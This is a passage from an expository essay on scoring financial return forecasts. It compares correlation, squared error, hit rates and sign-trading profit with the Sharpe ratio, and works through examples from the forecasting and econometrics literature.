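In the benchmark case, ranking forecasts by correlation gives the same order as ranking them by the Sharpe ratio of the proportional strategy, so the claim in *OFTER* that noisy returns make correlation unsuitable fails there. Correlation also needs no more data than profit, because its standard error over $T$ days is about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which gives it the same t-statistic as profit, about $\rho\sqrt{T}$.

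Firoozye and Koshiyama use the formula to argue that anyone who wants a high Sharpe ratio should maximise correlation instead of minimising MSE. They illustrate this by varying the parameters of simple filters of past S&P 500 returns. The Sharpe ratio rose almost in a straight line with correlation but had no steady relationship with MSE. For a filter with two parameters, the same MSE could go with a wide range of Sharpe ratios. The squared-position term probably explains much of this, because a moving average of past returns is not necessarily the right size for a forecast.

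They then recommend replacing ordinary least squares with total least squares, which measures errors at right angles to the fitted line. This does not follow, because in the data used for fitting, no linear combination of the same predictors has a higher correlation with the return than the ordinary least-squares forecast.

*Breaking the Trend* finds the same equivalence for trend-following, where the forecast is an average of past returns weighted toward recent days. It uses a 2014 model by Grebenkov and Serror, in which each return is noise plus a trend that fades over time. They derived the strategy's Sharpe ratio from the strength and persistence of the trend. When the trend is weak and fades slowly, their formula reduces to the correlation between the moving average and the next return. With parameters fitted to a portfolio of futures on commodities, currencies, bonds and stock indices,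 a 72-day average has a correlation of about 0.078 with the next day's return. Annualized, that is a Sharpe ratio of 1.25, against 1.24 from the exact formula.

In this model, the moving average that predicts best also has the highest correlation and the highest Sharpe ratio. This may not hold if there are trading costs, if the average return is not zero, or if returns are not normally distributed.

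### What the equivalence requires

Without normality, but still with zero means and a weak signal, the proportional strategy's Sharpe ratio is approximately

$$\text{SR} \approx \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{mean}(f_t^2)\,\text{mean}(r_t^2)}{\text{mean}(f_t^2 r_t^2)}}$$

The square root is close to 1 when the size of the forecast is unrelated to the size of the return. It falls below 1 when large forecasts tend to come on days of large moves, because the trader then takes the biggest positions when the market is most volatile. Correlation does not capture this because it standardises the forecast and the return separately. It also subtracts both means, which a trader cannot do.

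### Drift and biased forecasts

A forecast of +0.05 percent every day never varies, so its correlation with the return is undefined, and researchers would naturally count it as zero. A trader who follows it simply holds the asset and earns its drift, the average return. More realistic forecasts vary a little around a positive average, and Firoozye and Koshiyama give the Sharpe ratio for them. Let $S_r$ be the mean of the return divided by its standard deviation, and $S_f$ the same ratio for the forecast. Then

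$$\text{SR} = \frac{S_r S_f + \rho}{\sqrt{1 + \rho^2 + S_r^2 + S_f^2 + 2\rho S_r S_f}}$$

The table applies the formula to three forecasts. The average of each biased forecast is three times its standard deviation, so it is positive on all but about one day in 740. The last column is for an asset with the same yearly Sharpe ratio as the American stock market, 0.374.

| Forecast | Correlation | Yearly Sharpe ratio, no drift | Yearly Sharpe ratio, with drift |
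|---|---|---|---|
| Informative, unbiased | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Uninformative, biased | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Informative, biased | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.46 |

With drift, the uninformative forecast beats the informative, unbiased one. Without drift, bias cuts the informative forecast's ratio by two thirds, because the trader carries a large long position that earns nothing on average, but it leaves the forecast's correlation unchanged. Under the sign strategy, the biased forecasts would keep the trader long almost permanently, so the informative one would be worth almost no more than the uninformative one.

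Calculating correlation without subtracting the means restores its agreement with profit. The average of $f_t r_t$ divided by the product of the root mean squares of $f_t$ and $r_t$ is about 0.022 for the uninformative forecast, and so is its daily Sharpe ratio. This isn't always an improvement, because anyone can earn the drift by holding the asset, and ordinary correlation correctly excludes it. Macrosynergy's *How to measure the quality of a trading signal*, a guide for practitioners, warns that a good simulated profit with poor predictive power may be accidental, perhaps the result of a bias towards being long. Forecasting returns in excess of the market removes much of this problem.

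### Extreme returns

Over ten years, or about 2,500 days, the standardised products $x_t y_t$ in the running example add up to about 50. Suppose that the market then falls by 20 percent in a day, which is 20 standard deviations, and that the forecast for that day is 2.5 standard deviations above zero. That day's product is −50, which cancels the total from the previous ten years and reduces the correlation to about zero.

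The proportional strategy's total profit also drops to zero, so correlation is an accurate guide for that trader. The sign strategy would have made about 20 cents overall, earning about 40 cents over the ten years on its one-dollar positions and losing 20 cents in the crash.

When the forecast gets the crash right, the Sharpe ratio is lower than the correlation would normally imply. With a forecast 2.5 standard deviations below zero, the sum doubles to 100 and the correlation rises to 0.037. That would normally imply a yearly Sharpe ratio of 0.59, but the actual ratio is 0.45 because a single huge gain also raises the standard deviation of profit. Profit is somewhat uneven even when returns are well behaved. Firoozye and Koshiyama show that the proportional strategy's profit has a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of at least 9, compared with 3 for a normal distribution.

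Macrosynergy recommends rank correlation as an additional check when returns have extreme values. It replaces each forecast and each return with its rank from lowest to highest, so a fall of 20 percent counts only as the worst day. In the example of the badly predicted crash, the rank correlation would fall only from about 0.019 to 0.018. This is a better estimate of how informative the forecast usually is, but it doesn't reflect how much money the trader would have lost in the crash.

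### Calm and turbulent days

Volatility, the typical size of returns, changes over time, and so might a forecast's accuracy. Suppose that half the days are calm, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percent and a correlation of 0.06, and the other half turbulent, with a standard deviation of 2 percent and a correlation of −0.01. Let the forecast have a standard deviation of 1 in both. The average of forecast times return is

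$$\tfrac12(0.06 \times 0.5) + \tfrac12(-0.01 \times 2) = 0.005$$

The pooled returns have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(0.25 + 4)/2} = 1.46$ percent, so the pooled correlation is 0.005/1.46, or about 0.003. The good forecasts on calm days hardly affect it because returns on those days are so small.

A trader who divides each position by the day's volatility takes positions four times as large on calm days as on turbulent ones. The average profit is then $\tfrac12(0.06 - 0.01) = 0.025$ in units where the standard deviation is 1, so the daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.025, or 0.40 a year. A trader who ignores volatility has a ratio of 0.003 a day, or 0.05 a year. The pooled correlation therefore matches the strategy that ignores volatility, which a careful trader would not choose.

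The distortion can make the correlation negative. If forecasts are in percent and are four times as large on turbulent days, the pooled correlation is about −0.006, but the trader who adjusts for volatility still earns 0.025 a day.

The same arithmetic and remedy apply to a pool of quiet and volatile assets. In the example, dividing each return by a volatility estimate made beforehand, and correlating the result with a forecast of that scaled return, gives 0.025.

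Studies of many stocks often use a different remedy. *AlphaPROBE* (2026), a paper on the automated search for predictive signals, computes the correlation across all assets on each day and then averages over days. Every day gets the same weight, however volatile. The method does not correct for differences in volatility between assets on the same day, and it does not measure skill in timing the whole market, because it removes each day's average return. *AlphaPROBE* also takes the absolute value of the final average, so a signal that is reliably wrong scores as well as one that is reliably right. That makes sense if the researcher may reverse the signal before trading, but the decision to reverse it has to be based on earlier data.

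### Portfolios that ignore most of the forecasts

A daily correlation between forecasts and returns uses every stock, but many simulated portfolios hold only those with the highest and lowest forecasts. A model can rank the middle of the market well and the extremes badly, or the other way round. In *Trained, Frozen, or Absent* (2026), which tests whether a quantum-computing component helps a model rank stocks, the model with the lowest rank correlation has the highest Sharpe ratio. The paper therefore also sorts stocks into ten groups by forecast and checks whether average returns rise steadily across the groups.

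*Towards Financial World Modeling* (2026) compares 18 forecasting methods across 408 ways of turning forecasts into trades, repeated for several levels of execution quality. The choice of trading set-up could change the Sharpe ratio substantially more than the choice of model did. Correlation tracked a method's average Sharpe ratio across set-ups much more closely than its Sharpe ratio in any single set-up, so the paper uses correlation as its main score.

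The result supports correlation as a measure of information, though less strongly than it might seem. Averaging over hundreds of simulations removes noise from the Sharpe ratio, so any sensible score should track it more closely. An investor has to pick one set-up, and so still faces the gap between correlation and profit.

### The fundamental law of active management

A correlation of 0.02 earns little on one asset, but investment firms apply forecasts to hundreds or thousands. The standard formula for the gain is the fundamental law of active management, which Richard Grinold introduced and his textbook with Ronald Kahn made familiar. Menchero (2017), in *Rethinking the Fundamental Law of Active Management*, states it as

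$$\text{IR} = \text{IC} \times \sqrt{\text{breadth}}$$

IR, the information ratio, is the Sharpe ratio of returns measured against a benchmark. IC is the information coefficient, or correlation, and breadth is the number of independent bets. The law describes the best portfolio an investor could hold without constraints.

The law scales the Sharpe ratio across assets in the same way as across days. Trading $N$ independent assets multiplies the ratio by $\sqrt{N}$, just as trading on 252 independent days multiplies it by $\sqrt{252}$. In the running example, one asset gives 252 bets a year and a ratio of 0.32, so 100 independent assets give 25,200 bets and a ratio of about 3.2.

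### Why real assets give less

Real assets tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of profits has a correlation of $\kappa$, then $N$ assets are worth only

$$\frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\kappa}$$

independent ones. For proportional strategies with weak signals, $\kappa$ is roughly the correlation between the two forecasts times the correlation between the two returns. *Breaking the Trend* assumes that trend signals are as correlated as the returns, so it uses the average squared correlation between assets.

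If returns and forecasts both have a correlation of 0.3 between any two assets, $\kappa$ is 0.09. The 100 assets are then equivalent to about 10 uncorrelated ones, and the yearly Sharpe ratio is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Even an unlimited number of assets would raise it only to 1.06.

In theory, an investor can do better by hedging, using some assets to cancel the movements they share with others. Under some assumptions, the Sharpe ratio then grows with $\sqrt{N}$ again, whatever the correlations. *Breaking the Trend* rejects that result as too profitable to be credible. The calculation assumes the expected returns are known exactly, so it relies on hedges that look almost riskless but depend on small errors in the estimates. With many assets, it predicts a Sharpe ratio far above what the portfolio later achieves.

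Forecasting skill may also vary. *The generalized fundamental law of active management* extends the law to correlations that change over time. In a simplified version, suppose the true daily correlation across $N$ independent assets averages 0.02 over the long run, with a standard deviation of $s$. Chance adds a variance of about $1/N$ to the measured correlation, so the daily Sharpe ratio is roughly $0.02/\sqrt{1/N + s^2}$. If $s$ is 0.1, 100 assets give a yearly ratio of 2.2. Adding more assets cannot raise it above 3.2, because diversification reduces the chance variance but not the variation in skill, which affects all the assets at once.

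The results of Wu and colleagues give a rough idea of the total shortfall. Their best single model had a correlation of 0.094 with five-day returns in a broad universe of Chinese stocks, and its simulated Sharpe ratio was 10.97. With 3,000 stocks, the number they describe as typical for an equity market, and 50 five-day periods a year, the law would predict about 37. The simulated ratio corresponds to about 270 independent stocks. The comparison is only approximate because their strategy is not the one the law assumes. Even 10.97 was probably unattainable in practice, since they note that short selling in the Chinese market is possible only under special arrangements.

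The law is hard to use because nobody can simply count independent bets. Menchero writes that earlier versions gave no way to determine breadth for realistic portfolios, and he offers a new formulation meant to provide one. Polakow and Gebbie (2006), in *How Many Independent Bets Are There?*, estimate breadth statistically from the market itself, using the Kaiser–Guttman criterion, which counts only the common patterns of movement that explain more variance than an average single asset. An investor who infers breadth afterwards, by dividing the Sharpe ratio by the correlation and squaring the result, can make the law fit any portfolio.

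### A test on simulated and real forecasts

Carver (2025), in *R squared and Sharpe Ratio*, a blog post for traders, checked the part of the law that concerns time. For a forecast with a holding period of $N$ business days and 256 business days in a year, the law implies

$$\text{SR} = 16\sqrt{\frac{R^2}{N}}$$

Here R² comes from a regression of later returns on the forecast. Carver divided returns by recent volatility and scaled positions the same way, which avoids the distortion caused by differences in volatility between calm and turbulent periods.

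He first generated random prices and made forecasts by adding varying amounts of noise to the actual future returns. Each point on his charts was the average of 500 such series. With a holding period of five days, an R² of 0.01 gave a Sharpe ratio of around 0.7, close to the formula's 0.72. With an R² of 0.1, the ratio was about 2.3 for a one-week holding period and 0.3 for a one-year period. The weekly ratio is 7.6 times the yearly one, close to the factor of 7.1 that the law implies for trading fifty times as often.

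Carver then used real prices and forecasts, such as momentum, which follows recent price trends, and carry, which follows the income from holding an asset. Each point represented one trading rule on one instrument. The points were much more scattered, with more very low Sharpe ratios and fewer high ones, but the general shape was similar. At a horizon of about five days, an R² of 0.01 still corresponded to a Sharpe ratio of around 0.7. At about a year, there were few points, and an R² of 0.1 corresponded to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.5 instead of 0.3. Carver concludes that the real results "come close to confirming the fake results".

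The agreement on real data is weaker evidence than it seems. Carver removed every negative Sharpe ratio before plotting. R² discards the sign of the relationship, so a forecast that loses money steadily can have a high R², and these cases would have distorted the charts. He could have included them by plotting the correlation, which keeps its sign. He also measured R² and the Sharpe ratio on the same history, so a lucky forecast would score well on both. The test therefore shows that one score converts reasonably well into the other, but not that a forecast with a high R² will make money in the future. Each point covers a single instrument, so the test also doesn't show how much a trader gains by adding more.

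## What is lost when only the sign of a forecast is traded?

The *OFTER* routine trades on the sign of a forecast alone, so a forecast of 0.001 percent and one of 1 percent both lead to a one-dollar position. When forecasts and returns are jointly normal, the cost of ignoring size follows from the equation used for correlation. Multiplying the standardised return $y$ by the sign of the standardised forecast $x$ gives

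$$\text{sign}(x)\,y = \rho|x| + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\text{sign}(x)\,z$$

The last term averages zero, and the average of $|x|$ for a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8. The average profit is therefore $\rho\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the return. Each day's profit is either the return or its negative, so its standard deviation is nearly $\sigma$, and the Sharpe ratio per period is about $0.8\rho$.

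In the running example, the sign strategy earns 1.6 basis points a day on its one-dollar positions, or about 4 percent a year. Its annual Sharpe ratio is 0.25, compared with 0.32 for the proportional strategy. The half of the days with the weaker forecasts account for 20 percent of the sign strategy's profit but half of its variance. In the proportional strategy, the same days account for about 7 percent of both.

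*Breaking the Trend* credits the formula for sign rules to a 2003 paper by Acar and finds the same factor of about 0.8 between the two rules' Sharpe ratios in trend-following. Both Sharpe ratios rise with the same correlation, so the same moving average is best for both rules. If returns are normal and trading is free, a researcher who only wants to rank forecasts gets the same ranking by trading signs, but needs more data to distinguish it from noise.

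The sign strategy has a higher Sharpe ratio than the proportional strategy only when the correlation between forecasts and returns exceeds about 0.53, far higher than is plausible for daily returns. With a perfect forecast, the sign strategy's Sharpe ratio is 1.32 per period and the proportional strategy's is 0.71, because squared returns vary more relative to their mean than absolute returns do.

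### The hit rate

The hit rate also discards the size of the return. Under joint normality its value is a matter of geometry. Treat the independent standard normal variables $x$ and $z$ as the coordinates of a random point, which is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The forecast changes sign across one line through the origin and the return across another, and the angle between the lines is $\arccos\rho$. The signs disagree when the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, which together cover a share $\arccos(\rho)/\pi$ of the circle. Hence

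$$\text{hit rate} = 1 - \frac{\arccos\rho}{\pi} = \frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) proves the same formula and gives the example that a correlation of 0.05 corresponds to a hit rate of 51.6 percent. *Introducing the CZAR Loss* (2026) rewrites the formula in terms of the forecast's signal-to-noise ratio, which shows that rescaling a forecast does not change its hit rate.

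In the running example, the hit rate is 50.64 percent. Of 10,000 such forecasts, 5,064 would be correct on average, but chance would typically move the count by 50 in either direction.

The table shows how long each score takes to reveal the same forecast, in the sense that its expected t-statistic reaches 2.

| Score | What it keeps | Expected t-statistic after $T$ days | Trading days needed |
|---|---|---|---|
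| Profit of the proportional strategy | Size of forecast and return | $0.0200\sqrt{T}$ | 10,000 |
| Profit of the sign strategy | Size of return | $0.0160\sqrt{T}$ | 15,700 |
| Hit rate | Signs only | $0.0127\sqrt{T}$ | 24,700 |

Replacing a normal variable by its sign multiplies the t-statistic by about 0.8 and the data required by $\pi/2$, or 1.57. The sign strategy replaces only the forecast by its sign, while the hit rate replaces both the forecast and the return. The hit rate needs 24,700 days of data, or 98 years of trading, which is still less than the 40,000 days that a plain comparison of MSE needs.

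### Forecasts close to zero

About two thirds of the ideal forecasts in the running example lie within 2 basis points of zero, where a small error can reverse the trade. Suppose a forecaster adds a constant bias of 2 basis points to every forecast. The trader then takes the opposite position to the one the ideal forecast implies on 34 percent of days, and is long on 84 percent of days. If the asset has no drift, a bias of $b$ standard deviations of the forecast multiplies the sign strategy's average profit by $e^{-b^2/2}$. Here $b$ is 1, so average profit falls by 39 percent. The proportional strategy's Sharpe ratio also falls, by 29 percent.

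A bias of that size is hard to avoid. A forecaster who estimates the asset's average return from ten years of daily data will typically be off by about 2 basis points, or by about 6 with one year of data. An error of 6 basis points is three times the standard deviation of the forecasts, so it would keep the trader on the same side of the market almost every day, whatever the signal.

Random noise in a forecast similarly lowers the profit from trading its sign. In the comparison of two forecasts with equal R², the noisy forecast has the opposite sign to the ideal one on 35 percent of days, and its sign profit is 0.7 basis points a day instead of 1.6. Most of these reversals occur in forecasts near zero, on which the sign strategy bets as much as on larger ones. For this reason, some researchers repeat the test on only the largest forecasts.

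### Days that decide the total

The sign strategy takes positions of equal size, but some days still affect profit more than others. In the earlier example of a 20 percent crash, a trader on the wrong side lost half of ten years' profit, but that day counts as only one wrong call in the hit rate.

Jordà and Taylor (2010), in *Performance Evaluation of Zero Net-Investment Strategies*, illustrate this problem with a small example. A currency returns +2, +1, −1 or −2 percent with equal probability. Signal A predicts the small moves exactly, but its forecasts of the large moves contain random noise with a standard deviation of 10. Signal B predicts the large moves exactly but has the same noise on the small ones. The trader follows the sign of the signal.

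| | Signal A | Signal B |
|---|---|---|
| Root mean squared error | 7.07 | 7.07 |
| Correlation with the return | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Hit rate | 79.0% | 77.0% |
| Average profit of the sign strategy | 0.66% | 1.04% |

The two signals have equal forecast errors because noise enters half of the forecasts in each. Their correlations, which Jordà and Taylor do not report, are equal for the same reason. Signal A has the higher hit rate because noise is less likely to reverse the sign of a forecast of 2 than of a forecast of 1. But all of A's sign errors fall on the large moves, so B earns 58 percent more.

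Signals A and B have the same correlation, and the proportional strategy earns the same average profit from both, but its Sharpe ratio is 0.18 per period with A and 0.35 with B. With A, the largest errors in position coincide with the largest returns. Of the scores in the example, only those computed from profit distinguish the signals in the way a trader would want.

Jordà and Taylor conclude, in a 2011 version of the paper, that getting the direction right matters most when the potential gain or loss is large. They also question using zero as the dividing line between buying and selling. They instead try every possible threshold and plot the share of rising periods that the forecast classifies correctly against the share of falling periods. The curve depends only on how the forecast ranks the periods, so a constant bias doesn't affect it. They adapt the method to weight periods by their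 returns. Using it, they find that several well-known predictors of American stock returns produced consistently profitable trades out of sample, although Goyal and Welch had earlier dismissed those predictors because of their squared errors.

### Markets that usually rise

If a market rises on 53 percent of days, a forecaster who says "up" every day has a hit rate of 53 percent. A skilled forecaster who says "up" half the time would need a correlation of about 0.094 to match that, almost five times the correlation in the running example. Always buying can also be more profitable. With the drift assumed earlier for the biased forecasts, it earns 2.4 basis points a day, compared with 1.6 for the informed trader who switches sides.

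The problem is worse over longer horizons. *A Hybrid LSTM-XGBoost Framework for Multi-Horizon Stock Return Prediction* (2026) reports a hit rate of 57.0 percent for forecasts 30 days ahead, 64.4 percent at 90 days and 97.6 percent at 365 days. The sample comes from the long rise in share prices after 2010, and a forecast that is always positive does at least as well as the model at every horizon. The paper makes this comparison itself and rightly concludes that its hit rates are no evidence of skill.

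*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (2026) tests a general-purpose forecasting model on stocks. Its main score is the model's hit rate minus the hit rate of always predicting a rise over the same periods. The paper also reports balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rates on rises and on falls. A forecast that always predicts the same direction scores exactly 50 percent on this measure, whatever the market does.

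The mix of rises and falls can affect squared error too. Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero (2006), in *Forecasting Stock Price Changes*, forecast monthly excess returns on the S&P 500 with eleven predictors, and about 60 percent of the months in their test were positive. The historical average had an MSE of 0.159 in positive months and 0.278 in the other months. They then drew test samples with different shares of negative months. The historical average had a lower MSE than a weighted average of many regressions when 25 percent of the months were negative (0.188 against 0.194), but a higher one when 50 percent were (0.218 against 0.211). A forecast that is always mildly optimistic benefits from a rising test period under either score.

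### Direction without a change in expected return

A forecaster may even predict direction correctly without knowing anything about when returns will be high. Christoffersen and Diebold (2006), in *Financial Asset Returns, Direction-of-Change Forecasting, and Volatility Dynamics*, show that if the average return is not zero, changes in volatility alone make the sign predictable. With normally distributed returns, the probability of a rise is

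$$P(r_t > 0) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma_t}\right)$$

where $\mu$ is the average return, $\sigma_t$ is that day's volatility and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Let $\mu$ be 0.04 percent every day. When volatility is 0.5 percent, the market rises on 53.2 percent of days. When volatility is 2 percent, it rises on 50.8 percent. The average return is the same, but in turbulent periods the typical move is so large that the small upward drift rarely decides which side of zero it lands on.

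Volatility is much easier to forecast than returns, so this kind of predictability should be common. The sign strategy can't use it, because the probability of a rise never drops below one half and the trader stays long throughout. If half the days are calm and half turbulent, the strategy's yearly Sharpe ratio is 0.44. A mean-variance investor would use the same information to size the position, holding 16 times as much on calm days as on turbulent ones, and would have a Sharpe ratio of 0.92.

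*The Bounce Has No Direction* (2026) finds something similar in real data for the S&P 500 fund SPY. The fund's daily returns have a correlation of −0.081 with the previous day's, which implies an average move of about −8 basis points after a 1 percent rise. This pattern comes from the size of moves, not their direction. The evidence for a rule that buys after every down day and sells after every up day is not statistically significant (p = 0.11). Under joint normality, a correlation of that size would imply a hit rate of 52.6 percent, so trading only the sign discards more here than the benchmark formulas predict.

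### Tests that subtract the free part

Econometricians have long known that a hit rate needs a baseline. Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, devised the standard test, which assumes no particular distribution for returns. The version in statsmodels, a Python library for statistics, compares the actual hit rate with $h_0$, the rate expected if forecast and return had unrelated signs:

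$$h_0 = uv + (1-u)(1-v)$$

Here $u$ is the share of periods with a positive return and $v$ the share with a positive forecast. If the market rises on 53 percent of days and the forecast is positive on 90 percent, the expected rate is 52.4 percent, so only the excess over 52.4 percent counts. A forecast that is always positive has zero excess.

The test divides the difference by its standard error, and the resulting statistic simplifies to $\sqrt{T}$ times the ordinary correlation between the two series of signs. The test therefore removes the advantage of a rising market but still counts a missed crash as a single error.

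A forecast can also pass the test while missing most of the falls. Suppose that 60 of 100 months are positive, and that a forecast is negative in only 10 months, 7 of them correctly. It gets 64 months right against an expected 58, and the statistic is 2.04, which is significant at the 5 percent level, but it misses 33 of the 40 falls. Similarly, Rodríguez and Sosvilla-Rivero found that their models passed the test although they predicted negative months badly. None of the models did better than random guesses matched to a fixed proportion of rises and falls.

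Anatolyev and Gerko (2005), in *A trading approach to testing for predictability*, replace the sign of the return with the return itself. Their statistic starts from the average profit of the sign strategy and subtracts the part that an uninformed trader with the same average position would have earned:

$$\text{mean}\big(\text{sign}(f_t)\,r_t\big) - \text{mean}\big(\text{sign}(f_t)\big)\times\text{mean}(r_t)$$

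In the asset that drifts upward by 2.4 basis points a day, a trader whose uninformative forecast is positive on 90 percent of days has an average position of 0.8 dollars and earns an average of 1.9 basis points a day. That is more than the 1.6 earned by the informed trader in the running example. The subtraction reduces the uninformed trader's profit to zero but leaves the informed trader's at 1.6, because the informed trader is long half the time and so has an average position of zero.

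In its simple form, the statistic is $\sqrt{T}$ times the correlation between the forecast's sign and the return. The data requirements calculated for the sign strategy therefore apply to it, and it should need about a third less data than the Pesaran–Timmermann test to detect a weak normal signal. Anatolyev's simulations in *Nonparametric Retrospection and Monitoring of Predictability of Financial Returns* confirm that the statistic gives a more powerful test than Pesaran–Timmermann when returns depend on their own past values.

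The same simulations include returns whose volatility changes while the expected return stays constant, so their signs are predictable in Christoffersen and Diebold's sense. The direction test rejected its null hypothesis for these returns about as rarely as for entirely unpredictable ones, probably because the forecast in the simulation was the sum of the two previous returns, which carries little information about volatility.

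The subtraction can introduce an error. *A Simple Out-of-Sample Test of Predictability against the Random Walk Benchmark* (2022) considers returns that average zero and are unpredictable. The subtracted term should then be zero, but it is positive on average when a model forecasts from recent returns, as many do. A run of good returns makes later forecasts positive, so the average position and the average return move together. In the paper's simplest case, the forecast is yesterday's return. With 252 forecasts and a 1 percent standard deviation of returns, the subtracted term would average about 0.3 basis points, a fifth of the sign profit in the running example.

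The paper proposes dropping the term, which leaves the plain t-statistic of the sign strategy's profit. In its simulations, this simpler test has more accurate error rates and more power. The test is a sensible choice for exchange rates or for returns in excess of the market, whose average is close to zero. With a stock index, a trader would again score well just for being long.

### What a hit rate implies about R²

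Zhang (2026) argues in *A Quadratic Link between Out-of-Sample R2 and Directional Accuracy* that a hit rate of 55 percent implies a small R². Researchers often report such a hit rate together with an R² close to zero or below it, and regard the two as contradictory.

The derivation separates the return into a sign and a magnitude, $r_t = S_t M_t$. Let $D_t$ be the sign of the forecast and $p$ the probability that it is right. Zhang makes two assumptions:

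1. Given what the forecaster knows, whether the sign is right is independent of the magnitude of the return, and $p$ is the same in every period.
2. The magnitude is $M_t = \sigma_t|z_t|$, where the forecaster knows the volatility $\sigma_t$ in advance and the average of $|z_t|$ is constant.

The sign of the return matches $D_t$ with probability $p$ and is the opposite with probability $1-p$, so its expected value is $(2p-1)D_t$. Multiplying by the expected magnitude gives the forecast that minimises MSE:

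$$f_t = D_t\,(2p-1)\,\sigma_t\,\text{mean}(|z_t|)$$

The error of an optimal forecast is uncorrelated with the forecast, so R² against a forecast of zero is the average squared forecast divided by the average squared return:

$$R^2 = \kappa\,(2p-1)^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\text{mean}(\sigma_t^2)\,\text{mean}(|z_t|)^2}{\text{mean}(r_t^2)}$$

The constant $\kappa$ depends on the shape of the return distribution. It is $2/\pi$, or about 0.64, for normal returns and lower for heavy-tailed returns, whose typical move is smaller relative to their standard deviation. Zhang estimates 0.55 for daily returns on the S&P 500 and 0.48 for the Dow Jones. At a hit rate of 55 percent, $(2p-1)^2$ is 0.01, so the R² is 0.0064 for normal returns, 0.0055 for the S&P 500 and 0.0048 for the Dow.

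The assumption of a constant $p$ matters a lot. In the running example, the formula gives an R² of 0.0001 for a hit rate of 50.64 percent, but the true value is 0.0004. Under joint normality, large forecasts are right more often than small ones, and the R² reflects this. A hit rate of 55 percent would then require a correlation of 0.156 and an R² of 0.024, almost four times Zhang's figure. The formula applies to a forecaster who knows only the direction and the day's volatility, and for that forecaster the sign strategy with volatility-adjusted positions discards no information.

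Zhang tested the link by simulation. The data were daily index returns, on a series for the S&P 500 that starts in 1789 and one for the Dow that starts in 1896, with the last 20 percent of each held back for evaluation. Artificial sign forecasts had 20 levels of accuracy between 50 and 100 percent, with 100 repetitions of each. A standard volatility model supplied the magnitudes, and three scaling rules turned them into forecasts:

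- Forecasts scaled by least squares followed the theoretical curve, though some had a negative R² by chance at modest hit rates.
- Forecasts scaled to the average size of the returns, as if the direction were certain, often had a negative R².
- Forecasts that were three times as large when the sign was right as when it was wrong lay well above the curve. They stand for skill at knowing when to be confident, but Zhang notes that the simulation had to use the outcome itself to create them.

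The negative values under the second rule follow from the decomposition of MSE. If every forecast has the full expected magnitude, the profit term is $2\kappa(2p-1)$ and the squared position is $\kappa$. R² is the difference, $\kappa(4p-3)$, which is negative for any hit rate below 75 percent. At a hit rate of 55 percent, R² is about −0.44 for the S&P 500, although the forecasts get the direction right as often as the optimal forecast does.

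Zhang cites a review that puts typical hit rates in the literature between 55 and 60 percent. Such rates would be very high for daily forecasts of a single asset. With normal returns, a 55 percent hit rate gives the sign strategy a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 under Zhang's assumptions and 2.0 if forecasts and returns are jointly normal. Rising markets, longer horizons and selective reporting probably explain much of why the reported rates are so high.

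### The case for trading signs

The main reason to ignore the size of a forecast is that the size may be wrong. Cook's teaching guide *Directional Forecasting, Forecasting Accuracy and Making Profits* gives an extreme example with two artificial forecasts of the same 100 values. The first has an MSE of 11 and a Pesaran–Timmermann statistic of 0.75, so it does not predict direction significantly better than chance. The second has an MSE of 44,558 but a statistic of 10.05, about the maximum for 100 observations, so it must have predicted nearly every direction correctly.

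A constant error of scale doesn't harm the proportional strategy's Sharpe ratio either, so this case is more an argument against MSE than for signs. Signs have an advantage when the scale is unstable, for example because the forecaster refits the model every month and the coefficients jump around. If an independent, random positive factor multiplies each ideal forecast, the sign strategy is unaffected, but the proportional strategy's Sharpe ratio falls below the sign strategy's once the factor's standard deviation exceeds about 76 percent of its mean. Errors of that size are common in coefficients estimated from a weak signal.

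Evidence from the American stock market is similar. Han (2006), in *Return Predictability, Economic Profits, and Model Mis-Specification*, used several models to divide money between the S&P 500 and one-month Treasury bills, with predictors such as interest rates and the dividend yield. One model had an out-of-sample Sharpe ratio of 0.08 when the investor could take positions of any size, and 0.56 when the investor could neither borrow nor sell short. Holding the index had a ratio of 0.43. The unrestricted positions were often extreme, presumably because of estimation error.

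Han then tried a switching strategy, which holds the index if the forecast excess return is positive and Treasury bills otherwise. For a model based on the Treasury bill yield and the gap in yields between risky and safe corporate bonds, switching raised the Sharpe ratio from 0.65 under the no-borrowing, no-shorting rule to 0.74, and the risk-adjusted return by 1.24 percentage points a year. Han concludes that investors do better to predict only the sign, because noise in returns makes the size of the expected return too hard to estimate.

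The comparison supports a narrower conclusion. Because the investor could not borrow or sell short, they already held either nothing or everything in the index about 70 percent of the time, and the two strategies differed only in the remaining 30 percent. The ban on short selling also meant that a wrong negative forecast cost the investor the market's return, not twice that amount. Han's results support limiting position size at least as much as they support trading only on the sign.

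Later work often uses the same switching rule to compare models. *A new decomposition approach to modeling financial returns* (2026), which models the sign of a return conditional on its magnitude, justifies the rule on the grounds that it is important to get the direction right when large profits or losses are at stake. But the rule invests the same share of wealth whenever the forecast is positive, so a model gains no advantage from predicting which months will bring large profits or losses.

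A forecast of direction can also be a probability instead of just a sign. *Directional information in equity returns* (2024) ranks stocks by their probability of a positive return, buys those with the highest probability and sells those with the lowest. The strategy earns about 1 percent a month beyond what standard risk models explain, with a higher Sharpe ratio and fewer crashes than momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners and selling recent losers. A sign strategy applied to the same forecasts would treat a stock with a 51 percent chance of rising the same as one with a 60 percent chance.

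## What does profit per dollar traded measure?

The sign strategy in the running example earns 1.6 basis points a day on a one-dollar position. How much of that a trader could keep after trading costs depends on how often the position changes, which none of the scores so far takes into account. Dividing profit by the dollars traded would take it into account, but many papers that report "profit per dollar traded" divide by something else.

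### Dollars held and dollars traded

For both OFTER and their options study, Michael and colleagues divide total profit by the dollars held, counting one dollar for each day, and do not count trades. Someone who buys one dollar of a fund and sells it a year later has traded about two dollars, but this calculation divides the profit by 252, the number of trading days in a year.

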